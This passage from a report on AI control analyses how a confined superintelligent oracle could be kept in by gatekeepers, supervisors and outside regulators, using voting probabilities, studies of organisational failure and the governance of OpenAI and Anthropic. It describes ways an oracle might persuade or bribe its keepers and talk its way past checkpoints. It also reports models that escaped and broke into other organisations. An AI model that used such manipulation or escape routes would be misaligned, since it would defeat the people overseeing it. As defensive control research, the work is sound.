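The figure of 0.12 per cent also depends on the gatekeepers failing independently, which people who work together rarely do. They attend the same briefings and probably applied for the job for similar reasons, and one good argument might work on all of them.

Suppose that a tenth of each gatekeeper's 5 per cent comes from a single argument that would persuade all five at once. There is then a 0.5 per cent chance that the oracle finds this argument, and otherwise it has a separate 4.5 per cent chance with each person. The chance of a release under each rule becomes:

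| Gatekeepers who must agree | If they fail independently | If a tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.58% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 0.50% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% |

When three of five gatekeepers must agree, a small shared weakness makes a release five times as likely. Requiring more than three barely helps, because the chance of release can't fall below the 0.5 per cent chance that one argument persuades them all. Once a majority has to agree, differences between the gatekeepers matter more than their number. Hiring four more gatekeepers and requiring five of the nine to agree would still leave the chance at 0.50 per cent, while keeping the three-of-five rule and halving the shared part of the gatekeepers' risk would reduce it to 0.35 per cent.

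Gatekeepers can also persuade each other. Suppose the oracle has its original, independent 5 per cent chance of persuading each gatekeeper, but once it has persuaded at least one, each of the others has a 30 per cent chance of being persuaded by their colleague. The chance that at least three end up in favour rises to about 9 per cent, more than 70 times the chance if they never influenced each other. So the gatekeepers should vote before they discuss a request, without seeing each other's votes, and a supervisor should ask about any vote that changes after the discussion.

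Making gatekeepers differ is harder than hiring more of them. They could come from different employers and professions, and at least one could have no interest in AI. An argument about the lives the oracle would save might move a doctor but have little effect on an auditor who asks only whether the request meets the written conditions. It is better for all five gatekeepers to judge the whole request than for each to check a different part, such as the chemistry, the buyer or the wording. If each checked one part, three approvals would leave two parts unchecked, so all five would have to approve and one absence would stop the work.

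Some designs remove human gatekeepers. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes that isolated superintelligences check one another's proofs that they are safe to release. This assumes that the systems stay isolated and differ enough not to fail together.

### Why extra gatekeepers can weaken security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, illustrates Sagan's reasoning with an aircraft. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each new guard might be secretly working for the attackers.

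Sagan's two further reasons are that people shirk when they expect a colleague to do the job, and that organisations take more risks when they feel better protected. Shirking is the more obvious danger for gatekeepers. If five people review every answer, each may assume that the other four have read it properly. One remedy is to require each gatekeeper to write down what they personally checked before voting.

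Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation in which an organisation keeps hiring guards until it feels secure. Its capacity to supervise them stays the same, so infiltrators can get in more easily as the force grows. Security improved at first, then fell before reaching the level the organisation wanted. Shirking made this worse. Greater risk-taking did not cause a decline by itself, but left the organisation more exposed to infiltrators.

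This result comes largely from assuming a fixed capacity for supervision, and a real organisation could hire more supervisors. But organisations often add front-line staff before supervisors. If the invented facility doubled its gatekeepers to ten and kept three supervisors, each supervisor would have twice as much to check, and the five new gatekeepers would probably have been vetted more quickly.

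Bunn replied that nobody has public data on how strong these effects are, and showed how much the results depend on the assumptions. In Sagan's example of shirking, a guard working alone is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Five guards together are about 56 per cent effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, which makes five guards together about 92 per cent effective. With a multiplier of 0.95, they are about 99 per cent effective.

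Larger guard forces also have advantages that Sagan's figures leave out. A site needs enough staff to require two people for every sensitive task, and one traitor among 20 guards does less harm than one among five. Bunn also mentions guards at some US nuclear plants who said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A gatekeeper who believes that a superintelligence will get out whatever anyone does has a similar reason not to resist, and might be more willing to resist alongside competent colleagues.

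Five gatekeepers seem about right for the facility. Three can decide while two are on leave, and the group is small enough for three supervisors to know everyone in it.

### Many to release, any one to stop

Honest gatekeepers can release something harmful even if the oracle never tries to persuade them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates how much good the step would do, and some estimates are too high. If anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides. Many people could have brought rabbits to Australia and had not, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm".

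If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This formula gives the 23 per cent for five gatekeepers and the 41 per cent for five laboratories. Bostrom and colleagues model where p comes from by supposing that people's errors follow a bell curve. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of those errors, a person judging alone will think the step beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. With five people, the step goes ahead about 58 per cent of the time if any one of them can act alone, and about 3 per cent of the time if three have to agree.

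One remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose is to hold a majority vote and obey it, even if some people think the majority is wrong. Another is for each person to discount their own optimism. In one version of the model, somebody who shares the power to act with three others should act only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero. Few gatekeepers will do this calculation in the middle of an argument, so the facility should use a lock that needs three keys.

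Critics reply that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a little more of it did good.

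The objection has some force for warnings and leaks, and the facility has good reason to protect staff who raise the alarm on their own. It is much weaker for releasing a superintelligence, because a release may be irreversible. But a gatekeeper about to release the oracle may well see themselves as another Ellsberg.

The power to stop is different because of what mistakes cost. Suppose each of the five gatekeepers spots a dangerous answer 60 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 5 per cent of the time, and that they judge independently. The facility could hold an answer back only if three of them object, or it could hold it back if anyone does:

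| | Three objections needed | One objection is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding back a dangerous answer | 68% | 99% |
| Needless holds in 200 harmless answers | Fewer than 1 | About 45 |

The stricter rule causes about 45 extra delays and makes it about 31 percentage points more likely that the facility catches a dangerous answer. If one of the answers is certainly dangerous, the rule is worth having if releasing that answer would be more than about 150 times as bad as a needless delay. If there is only one chance in a thousand that any of them is dangerous, releasing it would have to be more than about 150,000 times as bad. A two-day delay to a vaccine can kill people, but a disaster involving a superintelligence could kill millions of times as many.

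An answer should therefore be released only if at least three gatekeepers approve it and nobody objects. Absent gatekeepers count neither for nor against. To get an answer released, an oracle would have to persuade three people without any of the others objecting. Expanding the oracle's access is harder to undo, so it should require approval from all five gatekeepers in both votes, held a month apart. Unanimity would be too slow for ordinary answers. If each gatekeeper independently approved 90 per cent of good answers and had doubts about the rest without objecting, all five would approve a good answer only 59 per cent of the time, while at least three would do so 99 per cent of the time.

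If anyone can stop an answer, the most pessimistic person decides, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto power of each permanent member of the UN Security Council. The facility can accept this problem as long as an objection only delays an answer until a supervisor has looked into the objection. A gatekeeper with a permanent veto could block the whole project, and colleagues would soon put pressure on them not to use the veto.

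### Approving by habit

A gatekeeper who has approved 150 harmless answers will probably read the next one less carefully than the first. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied this problem in 2005 by having volunteers look for weapons and tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets they missed roughly quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

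People can miss a large share of targets when the targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40 per cent or more in some laboratory studies of untrained people. A 40 per cent miss rate would match the 60 per cent detection rate assumed for the gatekeepers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. One dangerous answer among the facility's 200 would be a frequency of 0.5 per cent, which falls between those two thresholds.

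Training does not remove the problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single batch. The hospital's experts had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their everyday work, where cancer was rare, than the six radiologists missed in the batch, where half the images showed it.

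These percentages may not carry over to gatekeepers, because reading an answer about chemistry is different from looking for a gun in a suitcase. But people who approve requests from AI systems do seem to fall into a routine. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. It also found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Most of these requests were presumably harmless, so approving them was usually right. But if habit led each gatekeeper to approve a dangerous answer 93 per cent of the time, at least three of the five would approve it 99.7 per cent of the time, and a k-of-n rule would provide almost no protection.

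Several obvious remedies work poorly. Wolfe's group found that making people wait before they could respond did not eliminate the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team found a benefit from adding a second searcher, while Wolfe's group found none. Two people may miss the same target because both have stopped expecting it, which is another common-cause failure. Some misses happen because people answer too fast, and they notice the mistake if they get a chance to correct it. So a gatekeeper should be able to withdraw an approval at any time during the two-day wait.

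Planting known targets among the real ones is more promising. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, only a tenth of which contained a T. When they added 50 more displays in which the students could expect feedback about the target, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250. Whether the extra displays came in one block or at random intervals made no clear difference. Airports already similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance.

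The facility could write 40 flawed answers in the oracle's style and mix them with the 200 real ones. The supervisors would then know how often each gatekeeper missed a flaw, and could replace any who had become less attentive. They would also need a way to stop any planted answer the gatekeepers approved from leaving the building.

Planted answers help only with the kinds of flaw that the people who write them have thought of. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two different letters, planting one did little to help them find the other. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets drew people's attention to things that resembled them, without making people search more thoroughly. Gatekeepers who had practised on wrong doses and unexplained ingredients would get better at spotting those flaws. But a superintelligence would be likely to hide a different kind of flaw, one that nobody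 at the facility could write a realistic example of.

Too many alarms are also dangerous. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms. About 45 needless objections in six months would mean one or two a week, enough for a tired supervisor to stop reviewing them carefully. The facility should therefore track how often each gatekeeper objects and how carefully a supervisor reviews each objection, and cut the number of questions if the reviews get shorter.

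### How far authorisation delays slow a superintelligence

The time that approval procedures take may also be useful against a fast opponent. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated this with an artificial agent that has to make a series of discoveries, some of which it can reach only after making others. The agent starts with 10 per cent of the knowledge available in the simulation, and nine out of ten of the ideas it could test are certain to be useless. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the best idea available instead of one at random. The "superintelligent" agent does so 90 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 10 per cent. Both take equally long to test an idea.

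In a digital setting, where tests are quick, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one. Luuk then put checkpoints on ten of the discoveries that opened the way to the most others. Each checkpoint took as long to pass as 20 ordinary tests, and with them in place the superintelligent agent finished 2.8 times as fast.

It fell because a fixed wait slows a faster agent proportionally more. Suppose a job takes the fast agent 10 days and the slow one 86 days. If both also have to wait 32 days for approvals, they need 42 and 118 days, and the fast agent is only 2.8 times as fast. Luuk concludes that mandatory delays hold back a superintelligence disproportionately, and recommends requiring them before critical digital actions.

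The simulation does not test whether the checkpoints would hold. Luuk defines them as delays "that no amount of intelligence can bypass", and every agent gets through once it has waited long enough. Nobody at a checkpoint can refuse permission, and no agent can persuade anyone to shorten the wait. A cleverer agent is also only better at choosing among existing ideas, and can't invent a quicker way to test them. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of an argument, not as a model of real AI systems.

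Luuk accepts that a superintelligence might manipulate people, but argues that checkpoints could still hold because one conversation can't transfer decisive power if a critical action needs several people, physical keys and confirmation through a separate channel. One objection he considers is that every complex system has some flaw that a superintelligence would find. If that were true, he writes, controls would ultimately be futile and only the AI's own goals could protect anyone. He answers that whether such a flaw exists, and whether an AI could find and use it before people responded, depends on the particular system. This is fair, but the facility still has to show that its own checkpoints would hold, and Luuk's answer can't rule out flaws like the shared argument in the table of release rules.

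How much the delays help depends heavily on whether the fast agent can talk its way past them. In the illustration, if it avoided half of the waiting this way, it would finish in 26 days while the slow agent still needed 118, and its speed advantage would rise to 4.5 times. If it avoided all of the waiting, it would be almost 12 times as fast, a bigger lead than it had without the checkpoints.

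## Supervising the gatekeepers from within the organisation

Votes and waiting periods protect the facility only while its 5 gatekeepers abide by them. The 3 supervisors' job is to make sure they do, but the supervisors need checking too. Economists have described in some detail when such a chain of supervision is likely to work.

### When the chain of guardians can end

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasted two ancient opinions on the problem. A speaker in Plato's *Republic* finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The Roman poet Juvenal thought it useless to put wives under guard, because nobody could trust the guards either. If Juvenal was right about all guards, every supervisor needs another supervisor, without end. Having each guard watch several others only postpones the problem, since guards have limited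 time.

Hurwicz approached this by separating the game the rules describe from the game people actually play. The rules list the legal moves and what should follow from them, while the "true game" also includes the illegal moves and their real consequences. Enforcement succeeds, roughly, when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. A gatekeeper's legal moves are to approve, abstain or object. In the true game, the gatekeeper can also lie about having read the file or slip a note to a reader.

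Some enforcement needs no guards. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of drivers who use an unauthorised exit. The one-way link that carries the facility's logs to storage is similar because it works even if the engineers are dishonest.

The chain of supervision can also end with a person who would enforce the rules without being watched. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors" and thought they were rare but did exist. An intervenor has values that rule out cheating, and enough power, money or standing to make others behave. Hurwicz had in mind judges who honestly apply what they believe a constitution means. Only some of the guardians need to be intervenors, provided they can discipline the rest.

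The chain can even end without any such person. Suppose police officers are corrupt and the officials above them ignore it. If those officials are elected, voters can vote them out, which gives the officials a selfish reason to discipline the police. Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. They were not elected, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

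Hurwicz claimed only that such endings are possible, and some of them suit the facility badly. Voters can't punish a failure they never hear about, and very little news comes out of a sealed facility. Intervenors are vulnerable because the oracle can try to change the values that make them reliable. A supervisor who enforces the rules because a release could kill people may come to believe that confinement is killing more. The facility should therefore look for supervisors who would enforce the written conditions even when they dislike the result, as a good judge does. They will also enforce bad conditions, so somebody else must be able to change the conditions.

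Stings are easier to arrange. Each month, an outside body could stage a harmless breach of the rules for each supervisor to find. With three supervisors, that would give 18 tests in six months. Even if they reported all 18 breaches, the result would be consistent with a failure to report up to about 15 per cent of breaches. However, supervisors who knew that any breach might be a test would have a good reason to report it.

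### Why a supervisor might keep quiet

Supervisors who notice misconduct may still benefit from saying nothing. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) with a three-person organisation. The principal owns the organisation, the agent does the work, and the supervisor watches the agent. The agent's output depends on effort and on how favourable the conditions are, but the principal sees only the output. An agent with an easy job can therefore work less hard, blame the conditions and keep pay meant for someone with a hard one.

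In the model, the supervisor sometimes finds evidence of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing, and can hide evidence but can't forge it. If the evidence shows that the job was easy, the agent would lose the surplus pay, and so would pay the supervisor up to that amount to report finding nothing. If it shows that the job was hard, the agent is happy for the principal to see it. A supervisor who takes bribes will therefore hide evidence only when it shows that the job was easy.

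The principal can prevent this by paying for evidence. In later versions of the model, some of them Tirole's own, part of a bribe is lost on its way to the supervisor. The agent has to disguise the payment, a favour may be worth less to the person who receives it than it cost, and no court will enforce the deal. If *b* is the most the agent would pay and *k* is the fraction that reaches the supervisor in usable form, a reward *s* for honest reporting deters collusion when

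*s* ≥ *k* × *b*

Suppose a gatekeeper has approved an answer to help a friend's company and would pay the supervisor up to £200,000 to keep the job. If 30 per cent of that would reach the supervisor in usable form, a £60,000 reward for reporting the gatekeeper is enough to match the bribe.

The facility can also make *b* smaller. A gatekeeper who would be moved to other duties for a week after a first lapse has much less reason to buy silence than one who would be dismissed. This is another reason to keep first responses mild, although a gatekeeper who has taken money will still have a lot to hide.

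Real supervisors can invent evidence, so rewarding every accusation would produce false ones. The facility should pay only for reports backed by the tamper-proof log or another independent record.

Most collusion among 20 colleagues would probably involve favours rather than money. A supervisor who eats lunch with a gatekeeper every day may overlook a skipped check to avoid conflict. Such favours lose little of their value in the exchange, and because no court enforces these arrangements, they depend on the expectation of future favours. That is a good economic reason to give supervisors fixed terms.

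### When the bribe is a cure or a fortune

Tirole was writing about people in organisations, so applying the formula to an oracle that bribes its keepers is an inference from his model rather than one of its results. If the oracle offers a supervisor knowledge worth £1 billion, and half of that value would reach them, the facility would have to pay £500 million for an honest report. If the oracle offers a cure for the supervisor's dying child, probably no sum would be enough.

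No salary can match bribes like these, so the facility has to stop them from being delivered. A £10,000 reward would deter a supervisor from taking the £1 billion bribe if no more than one part in 100,000 of it could reach them. To get close to that, the facility would have to keep everything the oracle writes from supervisors, release each answer in a single version with no private copy, and prevent staff and their families from trading on an answer before it is published. Somebody would also have to check the finances of staff and their families for years afterwards.

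The facility can also reduce the value of the oracle's secret offer by giving staff an honest way to get the same help. A supervisor whose child is ill could propose a question about the disease for the list of 200 questions and then take no part in decisions about it. If the question is already on the list, the oracle has much less to offer the supervisor in secret.

Payment after a release is harder to rule out. A supervisor could not make a freed superintelligence keep its promise, so the promise is realistically worth very little. But the supervisor acts on what they believe *k* to be, and a persuasive oracle might convince them that it always keeps its word. Keeping the oracle's words from the supervisor protects against this better than any rule about money.

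A supervisor who has come to think that release is right poses a separate problem. This supervisor wants the oracle to cure everyone, and the release itself would deliver that. The facility can block this reward only by ensuring that one supervisor's support is never enough for a release.

### A ladder, a ring and separate branches

An organisation can arrange its supervisors in three basic ways. In the table, an arrow means "checks".

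| Structure | Who checks whom | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Board → director → supervisors → gatekeepers | Nobody inside checks the top, and bad news gets lost on the way up |
| Ring | Supervisors → gatekeepers → auditors → supervisors | Neighbours agree to overlook each other's faults |
| Separate branches | Gatekeepers release answers, supervisors can block a release or suspend a gatekeeper, and the director hires and pays; none can do another's job | Deadlock, or one branch quietly gains control of another |

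A hierarchy is easy to understand, and everyone in it knows whom to obey. But a warning has to pass through every level below the top. In Hurwicz's corrupt agency, complaints moved up the hierarchy less reliably than bribes. If each handover has an 80 per cent chance of passing a warning on, one that an operator sends through the gatekeepers, supervisors and director will reach the board about 41 per cent of the time.

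When guards supervise one another in a ring, every guard is watched. In Hurwicz's version, the first guard watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He says the ring works if watching produces truthful behaviour, but that assumes most of what the facility needs to establish. In a ring of three, one member of any pair is responsible for watching the other, so two guards are enough to hide a crime.

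A ring can also extend the oracle's influence to people who never read its words. Suppose the facility let its operators vote to remove a supervisor. The three readers are operators, and they are the staff the oracle is most likely to have won over. Their votes would give it influence over the supervisors, so no check on the supervisors should depend on the readers.

Separate branches work differently because each holds a power that the others lack. James Madison defended this design for the US constitution in 1788, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The design depends on people defending the power of their own office. If the director can decide the supervisors' next job or pay rise, the separation is mainly formal.

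Deadlock does far less harm here than in a government. If the branches can't agree about an answer, the answer stays inside, which is usually the safer outcome. Separate branches therefore suit the facility best, as long as a disagreement can never keep the oracle running when somebody wants to stop it. The same argument could still persuade people in every branch, and a shared wish to see the project succeed could weaken them all.

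### Rules for the three supervisors

The supervisors should have no contact with the oracle and read nothing it writes. But they also have to review any objection that holds up an answer, so a gatekeeper who objects should state a claim that somebody can test, for instance that the third step would give off a toxic gas. The supervisor sends the claim to an outside chemist and lifts the hold only if the chemist finds it unfounded. The supervisor judges only whether the claim was properly tested. Supervisors can safely read the 40 planted answers, since people wrote them.

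The supervisors also need access to the logs without going through the gatekeepers or engineers, but this access is no use if nobody kept the record. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The supervisors should therefore be able to order new kinds of records instead of having to accept the ones the engineers chose.

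Any one supervisor should be able to suspend a gatekeeper for a week, and extending the suspension should require two. An answer is released if three gatekeepers approve it and nobody objects, so a corrupt supervisor could get an answer released by suspending the two gatekeepers who objected. To prevent this, a suspended gatekeeper's objections should stand until somebody has tested them. Widening access requires all five gatekeepers, so it should not happen while any of them is suspended. Under these rules, a supervisor could still delay a release by suspending a gatekeeper, but could not cause one that way.

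Each supervisor should serve one fixed term, which the director can neither shorten nor renew. A supervisor who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The drawback of single terms is that experienced supervisors leave, and a new one may take weeks to learn what a normal log looks like. A six-month project needs only one term, but a longer project could replace its supervisors one at a time, so that two always know the routine.

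The supervisors need information that does not come only from the people they supervise. They can interview operators in private, talk to every reader who leaves, make unannounced visits and get test results directly from the laboratory. Boards often lack such sources. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI in 2022, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic arrange it

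Companies that hold back powerful models already have bodies of this kind, though they oversee whole businesses, not one machine.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Settle which models the company's safety framework covers, and otherwise recommend | The leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership | The board | Decide whether to deploy a model and what risk to accept | The board |
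| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Demand reports, and delay or halt a release | Presumably the full board |
| Anthropic's board | A trust elects four directors and the founders three | Choose and dismiss the chief executive | The trust, by replacing directors |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Elect and remove most of the directors | For one seat, a board committee and then the staff |

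OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines the leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. It specifies that the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. In Hurwicz's terms, members of the group may have an intervenor's values but lack the power to intervene.

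These seem to have remained the formal rules well into 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, refers readers to them for details of how the company governs deployment. It also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks for the purposes of EU law. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, but it was still applying the existing version on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* uses the framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of hacking ability. The September guidelines on safety cases proposed vetoes for several senior leaders, and OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify those practices.

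The board committee is more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent and that, together with the full board, it could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let the committee itself order a halt. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the committee. The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. The committee also hears regularly from representatives of the safety and security teams, so it doesn't rely only on the leaders, but both sources are inside the company.

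There seems to be no public case of the committee overruling OpenAI's leaders. In September 2026 the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is evidence that warnings can work inside the company, but it doesn't show what would happen if the leaders wanted to ignore one.

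A supervisor's power to remove someone has little effect if staff and investors can reverse the removal by threatening to leave. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

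Supervisors also depend on whoever assembles the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but nobody disputes that separate senior staff now handle subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. Unless the head of safety combines their reports, the advisory group could receive a good report on each subject and still miss a danger that falls between subjects. In the letter they wrote after their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep outside auditors inside the company and to write down how staff may work with them.

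Anthropic puts more power outside its management. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its public mission, and Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no shares in the company. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors and can also stop company decisions. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far these powers extend, because the trust agreement is not public (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so supervision ends with a small group whose members no outsider appoints.

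The trust has a majority on the board only when all four of its seats are filled. In early October 2026 one was empty, which left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not. The chief executive broke ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others while the seat was vacant.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. The structure planned for the sale gave the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A Chinese report, *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), explains that those votes let the founders elect three directors if a majority of them agree. It also describes a check on the trust. For one of the trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the trust's choice of director, or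 its removal of one without cause, and put the matter to a staff vote.

If the committee objects, the trust is sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders, and the employees decide who holds the seventh. Oversight is therefore partly circular, because the trust checks the board, the board oversees the managers, the managers direct the staff, and the staff can check the trust. Employees may know the company better than any trustee, but many presumably own shares, and their managers control their careers.

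The trust has used its power to elect directors, but there seems to be no public case of it removing one or blocking a decision. Nobody will know how strong it is until it opposes something that the founders and investors badly want. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on the structure.

### Supervising what nobody understands

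All of these arrangements assume that supervisors can understand what they check. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always made this assumption. Legislators may know less economics than a central banker, but they can question the banker, consult other economists and change the law. Rost calls the underlying condition "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental powers.

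Rost imagines a superintelligence with limited authority to govern and applies six tests: whether its authority is legitimate, whether people can hold it to account, whether they can correct it or shut it down, whether they can contest its power, whether its authority stays within limits, and whether the arrangement would survive under stress. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutions might repair two of these, the failures to limit authority and to withstand stress. The other two are that citizens could not understand the reasons for decisions, and that they would live permanently under a power they could not effectively contest, even if it always treated them well. Repairing these would require new political theory.

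Rost also argues that the checks would weaken together. An auditor may catch what a court misses when they oversee humans, but both would struggle with a superintelligence because they need to understand what it is doing. For the facility, this is a common-cause failure, and reorganising its staff cannot fix it.

Rost's argument is philosophical and has no experimental support. Its main case is a superintelligence that governs people, whereas in the facility people govern an oracle that only answers questions. The 3 supervisors judge 5 gatekeepers whose minds are much like their own. They can find out whether a gatekeeper opened the file before voting, met a reader in private or owns shares in the company that wants the answer. The oracle's intelligence makes none of these checks harder, so Rost's argument does not apply to a large part of the supervisors' work.

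Supervisors who ask whether an approval was right are limited by what people at the facility can detect. Suppose a gatekeeper follows every rule and approves vaccine instructions with a flaw that nobody there could detect. The supervisors will correctly find that the gatekeeper did nothing wrong, and the flawed instructions will leave the building. Their review adds no protection in this case because they could not have caught the flaw either.

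People can supervise experts whose work they don't understand. A hospital's directors can dismiss a bad surgeon without knowing any surgery, because they can ask other surgeons. But a superintelligence has no human colleagues who could review its work. Another superintelligence might be able to, if the facility had reason to trust it.

A record of results helps more. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can follow an authority without understanding its reasoning if they can judge how well it has done. The supervisors could likewise compare what each gatekeeper approved with what outside laboratories later found. This works only for harms that appear quickly, since a side effect that takes five years to develop won't be found until long after a six-month project has ended.

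It is safer for supervisors to ask gatekeepers what they checked than why they approved an answer, because the reasons may have come from the oracle. A supervisor can verify that the doses in an answer match published ones, but not that the answer will save a million lives. This restriction means that supervisors inside the facility oversee the gatekeepers' conduct but not their judgment. The facility therefore has to make sure in advance that no answer can leave if its safety depends on judgment alone.

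## Supervision by outside assessors, regulators and law

The 3 supervisors at the invented facility have fixed terms and their own access to the logs, but the facility still chooses and pays them. An owner who badly wanted the project to succeed could pick supervisors who wanted the same thing. Outsiders who don't depend on the facility might notice what its own people overlook. They can help only if they can get into the building, talk to staff in private and make somebody act on what they find.

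### The case against self-supervision

*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) calls most AI governance today "reflexive" because the company that builds a system also judges it. Sawaf compares this to a football team supplying the referee for its own match, which wouldn't be refereeing at all. Even an internal check that caught every fault would have this defect, since only the company could vouch for it. The check may also share the system's faults. For example, if a model judges its own answers, any drift in its values will also affect its judgement.

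Sawaf thinks outside regulators are little better off, because they learn about AI systems mainly from the developers' reports. This leaves them uninformed when a developer stops cooperating or does not know what its own system is doing. Sawaf proposes a separate "judgment layer" between the AI and its users, run by someone other than the developer. It would receive every message in both directions and apply public rules before anything took effect.

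Sawaf's precedents are courts, auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators, but they are not independent enough to support the argument. American drug regulators rely mainly on trials that manufacturers run. Companies pay their own auditors, and international rules let large banks use their own models to calculate part of the capital they must hold. These arrangements work, when they do, because an outsider can demand the underlying records and punish lies. Sawaf also treats a safeguard that covers only some threats as a failure, though a regulator who stops half of the dangerous projects is far better than none. At the facility, the oracle could also try to persuade a judgment layer that read every message. But it is hard to dispute Sawaf's basic point that the people who vouch for a system should not work for those who profit from it.

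Recent events support the case for outside supervision. In September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that people cannot fully rely on AI companies to report how safe their own models are (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan said companies had run models internally before much safety testing and without their usual safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some of that year's incidents but did not name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other organisations.

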